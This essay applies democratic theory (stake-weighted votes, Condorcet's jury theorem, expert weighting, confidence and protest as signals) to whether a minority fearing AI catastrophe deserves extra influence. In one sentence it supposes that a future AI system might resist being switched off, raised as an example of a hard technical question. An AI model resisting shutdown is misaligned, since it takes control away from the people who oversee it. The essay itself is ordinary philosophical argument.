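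Approximate weights would often be good enough. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, imagine a city voting on whether to allow taller buildings. One resident in ten is a renter at risk of losing her home, who would gain 100 units from the change. The other nine are homeowners who would each lose 1. With equal votes the proposal loses nine to one, although it would bring a gain of 100 and a loss of 9 for every ten residents. If an official put the renters' stake at 10 instead of 100, weighted votes would still pass the proposal, by 10 to 9. Flanigan and colleagues prove more generally that the damage grows only in proportion to the error in the stakes.

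People with money in AI companies may also have a lot to gain or lose, and it would be odd if a principle meant to protect vulnerable minorities gave them the most votes. Angell and Huseby, who defend a version of proportional voting, consider this objection as it applies to wealthy people in general. They reply that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest. A billionaire who loses one of many investments can live much as before, while a few poor people who lose a site that matters to their way of life may lose more. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

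Even the neighbours' stakes are open to dispute. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley argues that data centres, as far as he can tell, burden local people no more than other normal industries do, and that most of the alarming stories about them prove unfounded when examined. He also points out that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, so many people outside the town have something to lose if nobody builds the centres. An official weighting a local vote would have to decide whether Masley is right.

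### Why knowledge does not earn extra votes

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving several votes to educated people, partly because he thought they understood public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think unequal stakes can justify extra votes but knowledge cannot. An engineer may know better than other people whether a policy will achieve its aim, but that gives her no right to represent their interests, which she may not understand or care about.

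Brighouse and Fleurbaey are happy for experts to have more influence by persuading people. If an engineer gives voters good reasons and they change their minds, she influences the result through their own votes. They contrast this with fame, manipulation, threats and bribes, which sway decisions without giving people reasons. On this account, a computer scientist who fears AI may persuade as many voters as she can, but she has one vote like everybody else.

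In a footnote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey make an exception for cases where all the voters have common interests and differ only in what they know. They say it may be acceptable in those cases to give more power to the better informed. When interests diverge, they think extra influence should come through discussion instead. AI risk may seem to qualify for the exception because nobody wants to die, but the extra votes would go to people who know more about AI, not to people who are more afraid of it.

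### Whether AI risk is a wholly common interest

The exception applies only when people have the same interests in the whole decision, and slowing AI down has drawbacks as well as benefits. A catastrophe would kill everyone, but a delay would hurt some people much more than others.

Bostrom (2026) develops this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, and Bostrom assumes that if it goes well it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that success would raise this to about 1,400. Building superintelligence at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The world could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, and Bostrom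 argues that the best time to stop waiting differs from person to person.

Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A healthy twenty-year-old has about a 99 per cent chance of living another ten years, so her chance of reaching the new treatments is about 94 per cent with the delay (0.99 × 0.95) and 80 per cent without it. She should want to wait. A seriously ill man with a 20 per cent chance of living ten years has a 19 per cent chance of reaching them with the delay (0.2 × 0.95) and an 80 per cent chance without it. The two have opposite interests even though they agree on every probability, so theirs is a difference of interest by the test of whether it would survive agreement about the facts.

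AI risk therefore doesn't fit the exception, at least when the question is how fast to develop AI. A group of people with the same age, health, jobs and investments might fit it, but no country has such a uniform population.

Old and sick people do not always want faster AI development. Bostrom notes that they may care about their grandchildren or about generations not yet born, and that people differ over how dangerous AI is. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom gives his age as 58, hopes to reach 65, and calls the case for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He has fewer years left than a student, but he thinks AI may stop him from living them.

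### When the size of a stake is itself in dispute

The patient's stake in faster AI is large only if AI will produce cures soon enough to help him. The translator's stake depends on whether software can do her job, and everyone's stake in a delay depends on how dangerous AI is. Officials who allocate votes by stake have to answer these questions before anyone votes.

Suppose 100 people vote on delaying AI. Each of them would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, which the delay would prevent. Ninety are healthy and would lose 5 units each from the delay. The other ten are patients who would lose 60 each, because treatments would come too late for many of them. The ninety put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and favour the delay. The patients oppose it, as they would at any risk below 60 per cent. An official gives each person votes equal to p × 100 − c, ignoring any minus sign, where p is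 the official's own estimate of the risk and c is that person's loss from the delay.

| Official estimate of the risk | Votes per healthy person | Votes per patient | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 59 | 360 | 590 | Rejected |
| 5% | 0 | 55 | 0 | 550 | Rejected |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 450 | 500 | Rejected |
| 11% | 6 | 49 | 540 | 490 | Adopted |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 4,050 | 100 | Adopted |

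The result changes when the official's estimate rises from 10 per cent to 11, even though nobody in the group changes their mind. At an estimate of 5 per cent, the ninety healthy people have no votes, because the official has concluded that the delay would do them as much good as harm. They could fairly complain that the official had already decided the question they came to vote on. The official might ask experts for the estimate, but then the experts' opinion would determine how many votes each person had, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey refused to give experts even a few extra votes.

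Angell and Huseby note that any version of the all-affected principle must also choose whether to count the people a decision actually affects, those it probably affects or those it possibly affects. Nobody knows the actual effects in advance, and probable effects require an estimate of the risk, as in the table. Counting the largest possible effect avoids the estimate, and in this example gives each healthy person 95 votes and each patient 60. But then anyone who can describe a way a decision might kill people can claim a huge stake in it, however unlikely that outcome is.

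Religious belief raises the same problem. Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to build a mosque. He thinks that if the town had complete control over what people built there, it would probably refuse, because most residents think the mosque belongs to a false religion that sends people to hell. The proportionality principle seems to solve this by giving the Muslims more votes, since they would use the mosque and so have more at stake. But the Catholics could say that their children's souls are at stake too. An official can dismiss that claim only by assuming they are wrong about hell, or by ruling that stakes of this kind do not count.

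Brighouse and Fleurbaey do discuss mistaken beliefs. They recommend well-designed public discussion, and they don't object when people with conflicting but reasonably informed beliefs vote according to those beliefs. This is a sensible answer to how people should use their votes, but it doesn't settle how many votes an official should give each person.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's treatment of moral competence suggests a better answer. People differ in how well they understand and care about other people's interests, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat everyone above a basic threshold equally, because nobody can rank them in a publicly defensible way. Officials could follow the same rule for stakes. They would give neighbours extra weight when a noise meter can show how loud a building will be, and use equal votes when informed people's estimates of the effects differ by a factor of a hundred.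 Under that rule, the view would still help decide where to build data centres, but on the risk of extinction it would leave everyone with one vote.

### Measuring stakes without officials

Differences in turnout sometimes have the same effect as giving extra votes to people with higher stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that a minority of 40 per cent with high stakes can win under equal votes if more than a third of the other 60 per cent stay at home. Flanigan and colleagues propose a more deliberate method for cases where officials cannot estimate stakes, or cannot make a publicly acceptable case for giving one group extra votes. Each voter would divide a fixed allowance of voting power among several elections on the same ballot. In their model, each addition to the power behind one choice uses up more of the allowance than the last, as in quadratic voting, and voters do best by dividing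 their power in proportion to their stakes.

These methods spare officials from measuring voters' stakes, but they depend on what voters believe their stakes to be. Someone who thinks that AI is likely to kill her will turn out even when voting is inconvenient and put most of her voting power into AI. Strong belief therefore still earns extra influence, which the proportionality principle was supposed to rule out.

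In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) reach a similar arrangement from a different idea of equality. They ask whether dual citizens should vote in two countries, and argue that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. As Angell and Huseby explain the proposal, a person affected by decisions in several places would divide a fixed amount of voting power among them. The resident beside the data centre could use more of her voting power on the planning vote, and the person who fears AI could use more of hers on AI.

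Angell and Huseby object that this makes equal power an end in itself, when the point of a vote is to give people some control over their own lives. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and so have the same interest in Australian border rules. Since France has more power in the world than Sweden, Albert already has more power than Brita, so on this view he should have a smaller vote in Australia. That seems unfair, because the Australian rules matter just as much to him. Angell and Huseby would instead weight each person's vote on each decision by how much that decision affects her, whatever votes she has elsewhere. They concede in a note that an official body might find it very difficult to collect the necessary information, and might have to intrude on people's privacy.

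They also criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for giving more weight to people who are unjustly badly off. In one of their examples, a decision could wreck the plans of a woman who has her fair share but would barely affect a man who has slightly less than his. They think Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have to give the man more votes. This seems to be a misreading, because weights in the theorem come from the difference that a decision makes to each person. The man would therefore get very few votes unless the priority for the badly off were extreme.

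Their other, stronger objection is that citizens disagree about how much priority the badly off should have, and an official who builds one answer into the weights settles the matter without asking them. This would affect AI policy. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours building superintelligence sooner, since poor, old and sick people have less to lose and more to gain. An official would then have to take a side on justice as well as on the risk.

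### Speaking for people who do not yet exist

People who fear extinction often say they are worried for future generations as well as themselves. This could matter a great deal under the proportionality principle, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests deserve representation in proportion to their stakes, including the interests of people who cannot represent themselves. Future people cannot vote, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their votes to the trustees most likely to take correct account of their interests.

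If the fearful person were the trustee for future people, she would win every vote on AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Bostrom's argument that a future in space could support far more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people now. The post disputes this argument. But if Bostrom were right, and one group cast votes on behalf of all those future people, eight billion living voters could never outvote that group.

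Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue against giving parents extra votes as trustees for their children on the main political issues, where they think the whole electorate can represent children equally well. Parents know what their own child needs this year, but they have no special insight into her long-term political interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the case for letting the whole electorate represent future generations is even stronger. Most people have children or may yet have them, and designing institutions on the assumption that the rest have no moral concern for the future would be insulting and might make the assumption come true.

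This also makes the influence of living voters more equal. Suppose the official estimate in the example of the 100 voters is 10 per cent, so that healthy people have 5 votes each and patients have 50, and the patients narrowly win. If everyone now receives 100 more votes as a trustee for future people, the healthy have 105 each and the patients 150, and the delay passes by 9,450 to 1,500. The larger the share of votes people hold as trustees, the closer the system comes to one person, one vote.

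Opponents of a delay could also claim to be good trustees. Bostrom thinks that a well-behaved superintelligence could help humanity avoid wars and new biological weapons, so someone who wants to build it quickly may also be thinking of future generations. If the trustees' votes are spread over everyone, officials don't have to choose between the two sides.

Anyone applying this view would still have to decide how many votes future people should have. That depends on the risk of extinction, which voters disagree about, and on whether people who will never be born if humanity dies out have interests to represent. Bostrom's paper on timing counts only people who are already alive and leaves the other view for later work. Brighouse and Fleurbaey write about future generations as people who will one day exist, and do not discuss decisions that might prevent them from existing.

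## The view that questions of fact call for equal votes and open argument

Under the proportionality principle, everybody has one vote on the risk of extinction because everybody has the same amount to lose. Some theorists support equal votes for a different reason, which is that the question has a right answer. On this view, if people are voting on whether Mr Smith's cinema roof is about to fall, the others should listen to his case, but his vote counts the same as theirs however strongly he feels.

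### Votes as answers

The idea comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* he described citizens who vote on a law as giving their opinion about the *general will*, roughly their common good. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debate how far this idea can be defended. Estlund contrasts it with the more common assumption that votes express preferences and that a good procedure pleases as many people as it fairly can.

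Waldron's *Rights and Majorities* (1990) draws a similar contrast between two kinds of voter. One follows the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and her vote represents the satisfaction she would get if her side won. The other follows Rousseau and votes to give her opinion of what is good for everyone. It makes sense to consider the size of each person's satisfaction when adding them up, but, as Jones argued, the strength of an opinion is no reason to count it for more. Quadratic voting gave stronger opinions more weight in the hundred-person example, where each worried person's "yes" counted about eleven times as much as anyone else's "no".

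Rousseau thought that a citizen who sells his vote answers a different question from the one he was asked, because he says what would benefit some person or party instead of what would benefit the state. A legislator who trades away his vote on an AI bill does the same.

Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's claim that giving individual votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree sincerely even about justice and rights. Counting each person's view equally avoids declaring in advance that some views are worth less than others.

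Equal votes and open argument don't suit every political question. Rousseau thought the whole people should vote only on general matters that affect everyone. A planning vote on one data centre fails that test because the outcome affects the neighbours' sleep but not that of strangers. A rule to stop AI from killing everyone comes much closer to passing, although it would still burden some people more than others.

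People do not always vote in the way Rousseau had in mind. Estlund's dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), distinguishes how democratic theory should interpret a vote from what moves actual voters. He argues that a vote should be interpreted as a statement about the common interest, and selfish voters don't refute this because it isn't a claim about their motives. But anyone who wants to use the result of a vote as evidence about AI needs to know what the voters were thinking.

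### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known reason to expect a majority to be right is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, where each voter has the same probability, called *competence*, of choosing the correct one. If competence is above one half and the voters choose independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

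An example with three voters, each with a competence of 0.55, shows why. The chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.17. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.41, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so we add the two chances and get about 0.57. The same calculation for larger groups gives the following figures.

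| Number of voters | Majority right if competence is 0.55 | Majority right if competence is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows why Waldron says the theorem "faces two ways". If voters are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

A majority vote can work well even when voters are not equally competent. Miller (1994), in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, describes a group in which some people know the answer and the rest guess. If 10 of 101 voters always get it right and the other 91 toss coins, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. The guessers mostly cancel one another out, so the informed few decide the result without extra votes. This depends on the others really guessing. If the 91 are instead right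 only 45 per cent of the time, the majority's chance of being right falls to about 54 per cent.

Miller tested the effect on his own students. For each of 127 multiple-choice tests, he made up an imaginary student who always gave the class's most popular answer. Real students scored 62 per cent on average, while the imaginary one scored 87 per cent and typically came third in the class. But some questions had a wrong option that attracted a large share of the answers, and when Miller reused those questions in later terms, new students were drawn to it too, so even a class of a thousand would have done no better on them.

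### Whether voters are better than even on a new danger

A voter who knows nothing and tosses a coin is right half the time, so to do worse she must have something pulling her towards the wrong answer. Condorcet thought this could only be prejudice. He also thought large assemblies inevitably contain many ignorant and prejudiced people, which makes them more prone to mistakes. Waldron adds that larger countries have more complicated problems. So adding voters, which ought to make the majority more reliable, may also make the average voter less reliable.

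People may dismiss a real danger because nothing like it has ever happened, or believe in an imaginary one because they have seen many films about rebellious machines. Everyday experience corrects people's views about traffic or the price of food, but it has not been able to correct their views about human extinction. Miller's students had at least some experience to go on, because they had attended his classes. Most voters also have little reason to study AI for themselves, since a single vote hardly ever changes a national result. Miller, following the economist Anthony Downs, calls this rational ignorance.

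The result of a vote doesn't show whether the voters tend toward the right answer or the wrong one. If voters are independent and all have the same competence, the share of a large group that answers correctly will be close to that competence. So when 90 out of 100 people reject a precaution, their competence is probably either near 0.9, in which case they are almost certainly right, or near 0.1, in which case they are almost certainly wrong. Which conclusion someone draws will depend on whether they already trust the public.

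Condorcet's remedy was to have an unenlightened people vote directly only on matters of security, liberty and property, where he thought everyone could learn enough from their own interests. AI catastrophe is a matter of security, but wanting to survive doesn't help a person judge how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the dispute is about. Condorcet also suggested that people who can't answer a question may still be able to choose representatives who can. Waldron points out that this fails if voters choose representatives who share their prejudices.

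AI policy also offers more than two options. A government could do nothing, require safety tests, pause development or ban it. Miller extends the theorem to such cases by assuming that uninformed voters split evenly among the options. With four options and 10 per cent of voters informed, the right option gets 10 + 90/4 = 32.5 per cent of the vote and each of the others gets 22.5. But uninformed voters seem unlikely to split evenly among these four policies. Many would probably choose safety tests because they sound moderate, whether or not tests would be enough.

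### Whether voters are independent

The theorem also assumes that voters decide independently, but most people learn about AI from a few sources. Suppose that 101 voters divide about equally among five commentators and vote as their commentator advises. If each commentator has a competence of 0.55, the majority is right 59 per cent of the time, because there are only five independent judgments. Grofman and Feld, the political scientists whose earlier article started the 1989 debate, give a similar example. Nine voters with a competence of 0.6 reach the right answer 73 per cent of the time, but this falls to 68 per cent if five of them decide among themselves and vote as a bloc.

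Waldron argues that discussion before a vote, including campaigning, doesn't violate the condition, which concerns how people use their competence when they vote and not how they acquired it. A voter who follows her neighbour's vote without thinking adds no independent judgement to the count. If her neighbour convinces her with an argument, she is still using her own judgement, and may now be more likely to be right. Rousseau did say that the general will would always emerge if informed citizens did not communicate, but Waldron thinks he meant intrigue between factions.

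Few people can check a technical argument about whether a future AI system would resist being switched off. A voter who says that a computer scientist convinced her may have understood the argument, or may just have found the scientist trustworthy, and it is often hard to tell which. If millions of people trust the same three or four scientists, their votes contain little more information than those scientists' opinions.

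### Mixed motives

Even competent and independent voters may be answering different questions, a problem the philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises his example, and the same numbers fit a vote on AI. Suppose 100 people vote on a safety rule that would benefit 60 of them and harm the other 40, who work for AI companies or own shares in them. In each group, 80% think the rule would be good for the country. The 40 vote for their own interests, while the 60 vote for what they think is good for the country. The rule loses by 52 votes to 48, although most of the voters would benefit from it and most think it would be good for the country.

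| Group | For the rule | Against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who would lose, voting on interest | 0 | 40 |
| 60 who would gain, voting on judgement | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 48 | 52 |

The rule fails even though most voters would benefit from it and most think it right. A government that took the result as the public's judgment of how dangerous AI is would be badly misled.

Critics of Wolff have replied that error causes the damage, not the mixture of motives. The 12 people who voted against the rule were wrong about what was good for the country. If they had judged correctly, the rule would have passed by 60 to 40, even though the other group voted selfishly. If everyone had voted selfishly but the same 12 had been wrong about their own interests, it would still have failed by 52 to 48.

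The reply is sound where the common good is whatever benefits the majority, as in Wolff's example. It works less well where stakes are unequal, since a proposal like the wheelchair ramp can be good for the group as a whole and still be voted down without anybody making a mistake. In either case, if the safety rule passes by 60 to 40, we can't tell from the 40 votes against it how many people doubt that AI is dangerous.

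Miller offers a version of the jury theorem for voters whose interests conflict. A voter is competent if she is likely to vote the way she would if fully informed. If both sides are equally competent, and more likely to be right than wrong, the larger side will probably win. But a better-informed minority can beat it. Suppose a delay to AI would be better for 60 per cent of voters, each of whom has a 0.6 chance of recognising this, and worse for the other 40 per cent, each of whom has a 0.8 chance. The delay gets 44 per cent of the vote, 36 from the first group and 8 from the second, and fails. This is a realistic worry, because an AI company's employees are probably better than the general public at judging how a law would affect their own interests.

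### Questions that depend on what people want

If votes on facts should be equal and votes on wants may reflect intensity, someone has to decide which kind of question is being voted on. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction between *choice-sensitive* issues, where the right answer depends on what people want (such as whether a town should build a stadium or a theatre), and *choice-insensitive* issues, where it does not (such as basic rights).

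Dworkin used the distinction partly to defend judges' power to overrule legislatures. Bertram (2005), in *Dworkin on democracy and judicial review*, complains that it is hard to tell exactly what Dworkin is claiming. Dworkin thought that judges might sometimes decide choice-insensitive matters better, but also that it would be outrageous to let only lawyers and moral philosophers vote on them. A commenter on Bertram's post objected that the line between the two kinds of question is seldom clear, and that somebody must have the authority to draw it.

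AI policy shows why it is hard to separate choice-sensitive questions from choice-insensitive ones. Whether a certain kind of system would escape human control is as clear an example of a choice-insensitive question as any. How much risk people should accept in return for new medicines depends largely on what they want, and Bostrom's healthy twenty-year-old and seriously ill man want different things. A bill to slow AI development raises both questions, and a person who votes against it may think the danger is small or that the medicines are worth the risk.

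Legislators could separate the questions by asking for estimates of the danger first and then debating how much of it to accept. This would make it clearer who disagrees about what. But everyone would know how the first answer would affect the second debate, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a strong reason to argue for a low estimate.

### What a convinced minority may claim

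Under this view, a minority that fears AI catastrophe is entitled to a hearing but not to extra votes. The best case for the hearing comes from the jury theorem. If 101 voters each have a 45 per cent chance of being right and debate raises it to 55 per cent, the majority's chance of being right rises from 16 to 84 per cent. Waldron suggests several ways debate might do this. A few well-informed people may talk others out of their prejudices, and people who hear a range of perspectives may understand a complicated problem better. He admits that this is optimistic, since discussion can also confirm prejudices. People can also be persuaded by things other than sound arguments, such as a frightening film, and in equal numbers.

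Voters can answer only the questions put to them, so the minority can also ask for a place on the agenda. Many places let citizens force a debate or a referendum by collecting signatures. This takes time and effort, so people who care intensely do it more often, and strong feeling still brings some influence. Defenders of equal votes can accept this more easily than extra votes, because collecting signatures affects which question comes up but not how anyone answers it.

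Finally, the minority deserves a reply that addresses its reasons, rather than one that only notes "the strength of feeling on this issue." Under the formula p × L − c, a legislator who rejects a precaution must think that the catastrophe is unlikely, that it would be less bad than people fear, or that the precaution costs too much or wouldn't work. If he says which, campaigners know what evidence might change his mind.

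Someone who gets all this and still loses the vote may wonder whether she should now believe the majority. She has some reason to if she grants that her fellow citizens are independent and right 55 per cent of the time. For a person who had no opinion beforehand, a vote of 55 to 46 would then make the majority about six times as likely to be right as the minority. Estlund's dissertation treats the idea that an outvoted minority simply defers to the majority as a danger that democratic theory should avoid. *Rights and Majorities* offers an alternative, in which a Californian may vote for a lower speed limit because she thinks it would save lives, yet believe that the limit should stay as it is if most people in the state disagree. After losing, she changes her mind about what the state should do but still believes that lower speeds save lives.

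That attitude is easier to take towards a speed limit than towards AI. If the Californian is right, people will die, but the evidence will accumulate and she can try again. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone thinks there may be no later vote to correct the mistake. She could fairly ask for a precaution that keeps the question open, such as a short delay while researchers run more tests. But the seriously ill man can't get his years back either, so the majority would still have to judge which loss is more likely.

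### Controversial science

The political philosopher John Rawls set a stricter standard for public argument. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that citizens arguing about constitutional essentials and basic justice should rely on generally accepted beliefs and ways of reasoning, and on the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial. He thought that because the law coerces everyone, it should be justified by reasons everyone could reasonably accept.

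Warnings about a new danger have trouble meeting this standard, because new science is nearly always controversial. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed this for years, and British scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985. If the rule had applied to spray cans and legislators had followed it strictly, they would have had to ignore the warning when it was most useful. The United States in fact banned most sprays containing these gases in 1978.

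If the rule excludes the claim that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, it must also exclude the claim that advanced AI is safe, since prominent researchers dispute both. In practice this would favour developers, who can keep building without having to justify it to anyone. A more reasonable reading of the rule allows people to appeal to the disagreement itself. It is uncontroversial that Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction, and citizens can argue about how much caution such a disagreement calls for. They can also cite the results of well-designed tests on existing systems, even if the conclusions they draw are disputed.

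Rawls meant his rule mainly for constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it may not apply to a law that requires companies to test their models. A law that closed down a whole industry, or one that risked everyone's survival, would more plausibly count as a matter of basic justice.

### Citizens' panels

If open argument improves people's judgement, the effect should appear when ordinary people have the time and help to think a question through. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers and a chance to question experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2024, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab published the results of a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave, including how far they should imitate people. The same year, Belgium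 brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss what they wanted from AI in the European Union. Neither forum was mainly about catastrophic risk, so they are poor evidence on whether discussion makes people more or less afraid of it.

Even a forum that did ask about extinction could not mark its participants' answers as Miller marked his students', because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the participants' average estimate rose from 2 to 10 per cent, campaigners would say that people worry more once they understand the problem, and sceptics would say that the experts had frightened them. Organisers could learn more by also asking questions with known answers, such as what current systems did in published safety tests, and checking whether the people who learned most were also the ones who changed their minds about the danger.

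## The view that strong conviction is evidence

Equal votes on a question of fact make sense if nobody can tell who is the better judge. But a minority may care more because it has noticed something the others have missed, and then its alarm is evidence that the danger is real. Suppose Mr Smith has paid to see a film, looks up at the cinema roof as he goes in, and walks straight out without asking for his money back. His friends haven't inspected the roof, but they can tell that his worry is sincere, and they may well wonder what he saw.

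On this view, a convinced minority deserves extra influence only to the extent that its conviction makes it more likely to be right. It doesn't matter how much its members would lose or how miserable they would be. A defender of the view has to say how much extra weight better judges should get, and show that people with strong convictions tend to be better judges.

### Weights for better judges

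The jury theorem in its basic form gives every voter the same competence. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group whose members all want the same result but differ in their ability to see how to get it. The best rule for such a group is a weighted vote, in which a person who is right with probability q has a weight of

ln(q / (1 − q)),

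where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction inside the brackets is the person's odds of being right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which seem equally likely before anybody votes. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to say A if A is correct as if B is, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 1.5. If people reach their answers independently, the group can multiply these figures for everyone who says A, do the same for everyone who says B, and choose the answer with the larger product. Adding the logarithms of the figures picks the same answer, which is why the formula's weights are logarithms.

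| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

One person who is right 90 per cent of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60 per cent of the time (2.20 against 2.03), but not six (2.43). When she disagrees with all five, she has a 54 per cent chance of being right. A person who decides by tossing a coin has no weight. A person who is right only 40 per cent of the time has a weight of −0.41, so the group does best to count her vote for the other side.

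Weighted voting can be much more accurate than equal voting. In a group of the expert and the six others, a simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time and the weighted vote 90.1 per cent. But the expert alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, so the six others add almost nothing. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert or something in between. If two people are right 60 per cent of the time and a third is right 69 per cent of the time, they should take a majority vote. If the third is right 70 per cent of the time, the other two should do what she says.

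The formula also shows roughly how good a minority's judgement would have to be for it to prevail. In the hundred-person example, ten people wanted a precaution against catastrophe and ninety did not. If the question is whether the precaution is worthwhile, and each of the ninety has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the ten should prevail when each of them has a 59 per cent chance. If each of the ninety has a 60 per cent chance, each of the ten would need more than 97 per cent. A small minority should therefore rarely prevail unless the majority is doing little better than guessing.

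All of this assumes that the group already knows how competent each person is and that people judge independently. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, a later paper, considers dependent judgments. Neither assumption is safe when people are judging the danger from AI.

### Why confidence is not enough

A person's weight should depend on her competence, not her confidence. Someone who says she is 90 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time when she says so should have a weight of 0.41, not 2.20. If people's confidence always matched their record, a group could ask them how sure they were and put the answers into the formula. Weather forecasters' confidence comes fairly close to matching their record, because they learn the next day whether it rained.

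Strong feeling is even weaker evidence of competence than confidence is, because people can feel strongly about something without being confident it will happen. The fearful person in the first example cared intensely although she thought a catastrophe unlikely. Her feelings show that she thinks the risk is high enough to justify the precaution, but not how much evidence she has.

### Experiments on confident people

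Psychologists have tested whether groups do well to follow their most confident members. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of volunteers two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch that stood out slightly. Each volunteer decided privately which display contained the patch, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When the two were similarly good at the task, the pair did better than its better member alone. When the experimenters made the display harder for one of them to see, the pair did worse than the better member alone.

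Bahrami and colleagues explain both results by supposing that the partners tell each other how sure they are and go with whoever is surer. This works if "fairly sure" means about the same from each of them, but fails if one sees much less clearly and speaks with the same assurance. They calculate that a pair gains from talking only if the weaker member is at least about 40 per cent as sensitive as the stronger one.

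Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested people separately, paired them afterwards on paper, and for each question took the more confident person's answer. The pairs did better than their better members, even though the two people had never talked. But on questions that most people got wrong, taking the more confident person's answer made the results worse. Koriat concluded that people are more confident in answers that most others would also give, and that confidence goes along with accuracy only because most people are usually right.

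In Koriat's tests, the confident people were typically those who agreed with the crowd, which weakens the case for treating confidence as a sign of truth on questions where the public may be mistaken. This doesn't count directly against people who fear AI, because someone who fears extinction is confident in spite of the crowd. She may know something others don't, or she may spend most of her time with a smaller crowd that agrees with her.

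Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a way to find out when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. They asked people for their own answer and for a guess at how others would answer. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who know this also expect many people to get it wrong, because Philadelphia is much bigger. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 say yes and expect 90 per cent to agree with them, while 40 say no and expect 75 per cent to say yes. On average the group predicts that 16 per cent will say no, but 40 per cent do. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which here is "no". In their tests it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

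People who fear AI often say they once thought as everyone else does, which puts them in a similar position to people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. But the doubters have also heard the warnings and can predict that some people will believe them. Nobody has tested the rule on questions like this one, because there is no known answer to check it against.

Even when people can learn whose judgment is better, they often don't use what they learn. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) ran experiments on pairs in Denmark, Iran and China and found that less accurate partners gave too much weight to their own opinions, while more accurate partners gave too little weight to theirs. Showing them their scores did not correct this. So people discussing AI risk with an expert might still give her opinion no more weight than anyone else's.

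### Protest as a signal

Action that requires some sacrifice could be better evidence than confident talk, which requires none. An action is a *costly signal* when the sacrifice gives observers some reason to believe what the actor says. In Hill's model of elections, people make such sacrifices to show how much they care. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) works out when a political leader can learn something from a protest. In Lohmann's model, each person has a little information about whether a change of policy would be good, and protesting is a way to pass it on.

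Protest has a cost, and those who stay at home will benefit from a better policy as much as those who march. Lohmann shows that self-interested people may still have reason to march, because the leader is watching the numbers. But not everyone's action carries information. She distinguishes four kinds of people by how much they want the change:

- Some extremists want it so badly that they protest whatever their information suggests, in order to push the leader into it.
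- Other extremists stay at home whatever they know, hoping to benefit if the leader makes an uninformed decision.
- Apathetic moderates hardly mind which policy wins, so they do not think protest is worth the trouble.
- Activist moderates protest if their information suggests that the change is a good idea, and otherwise stay at home.

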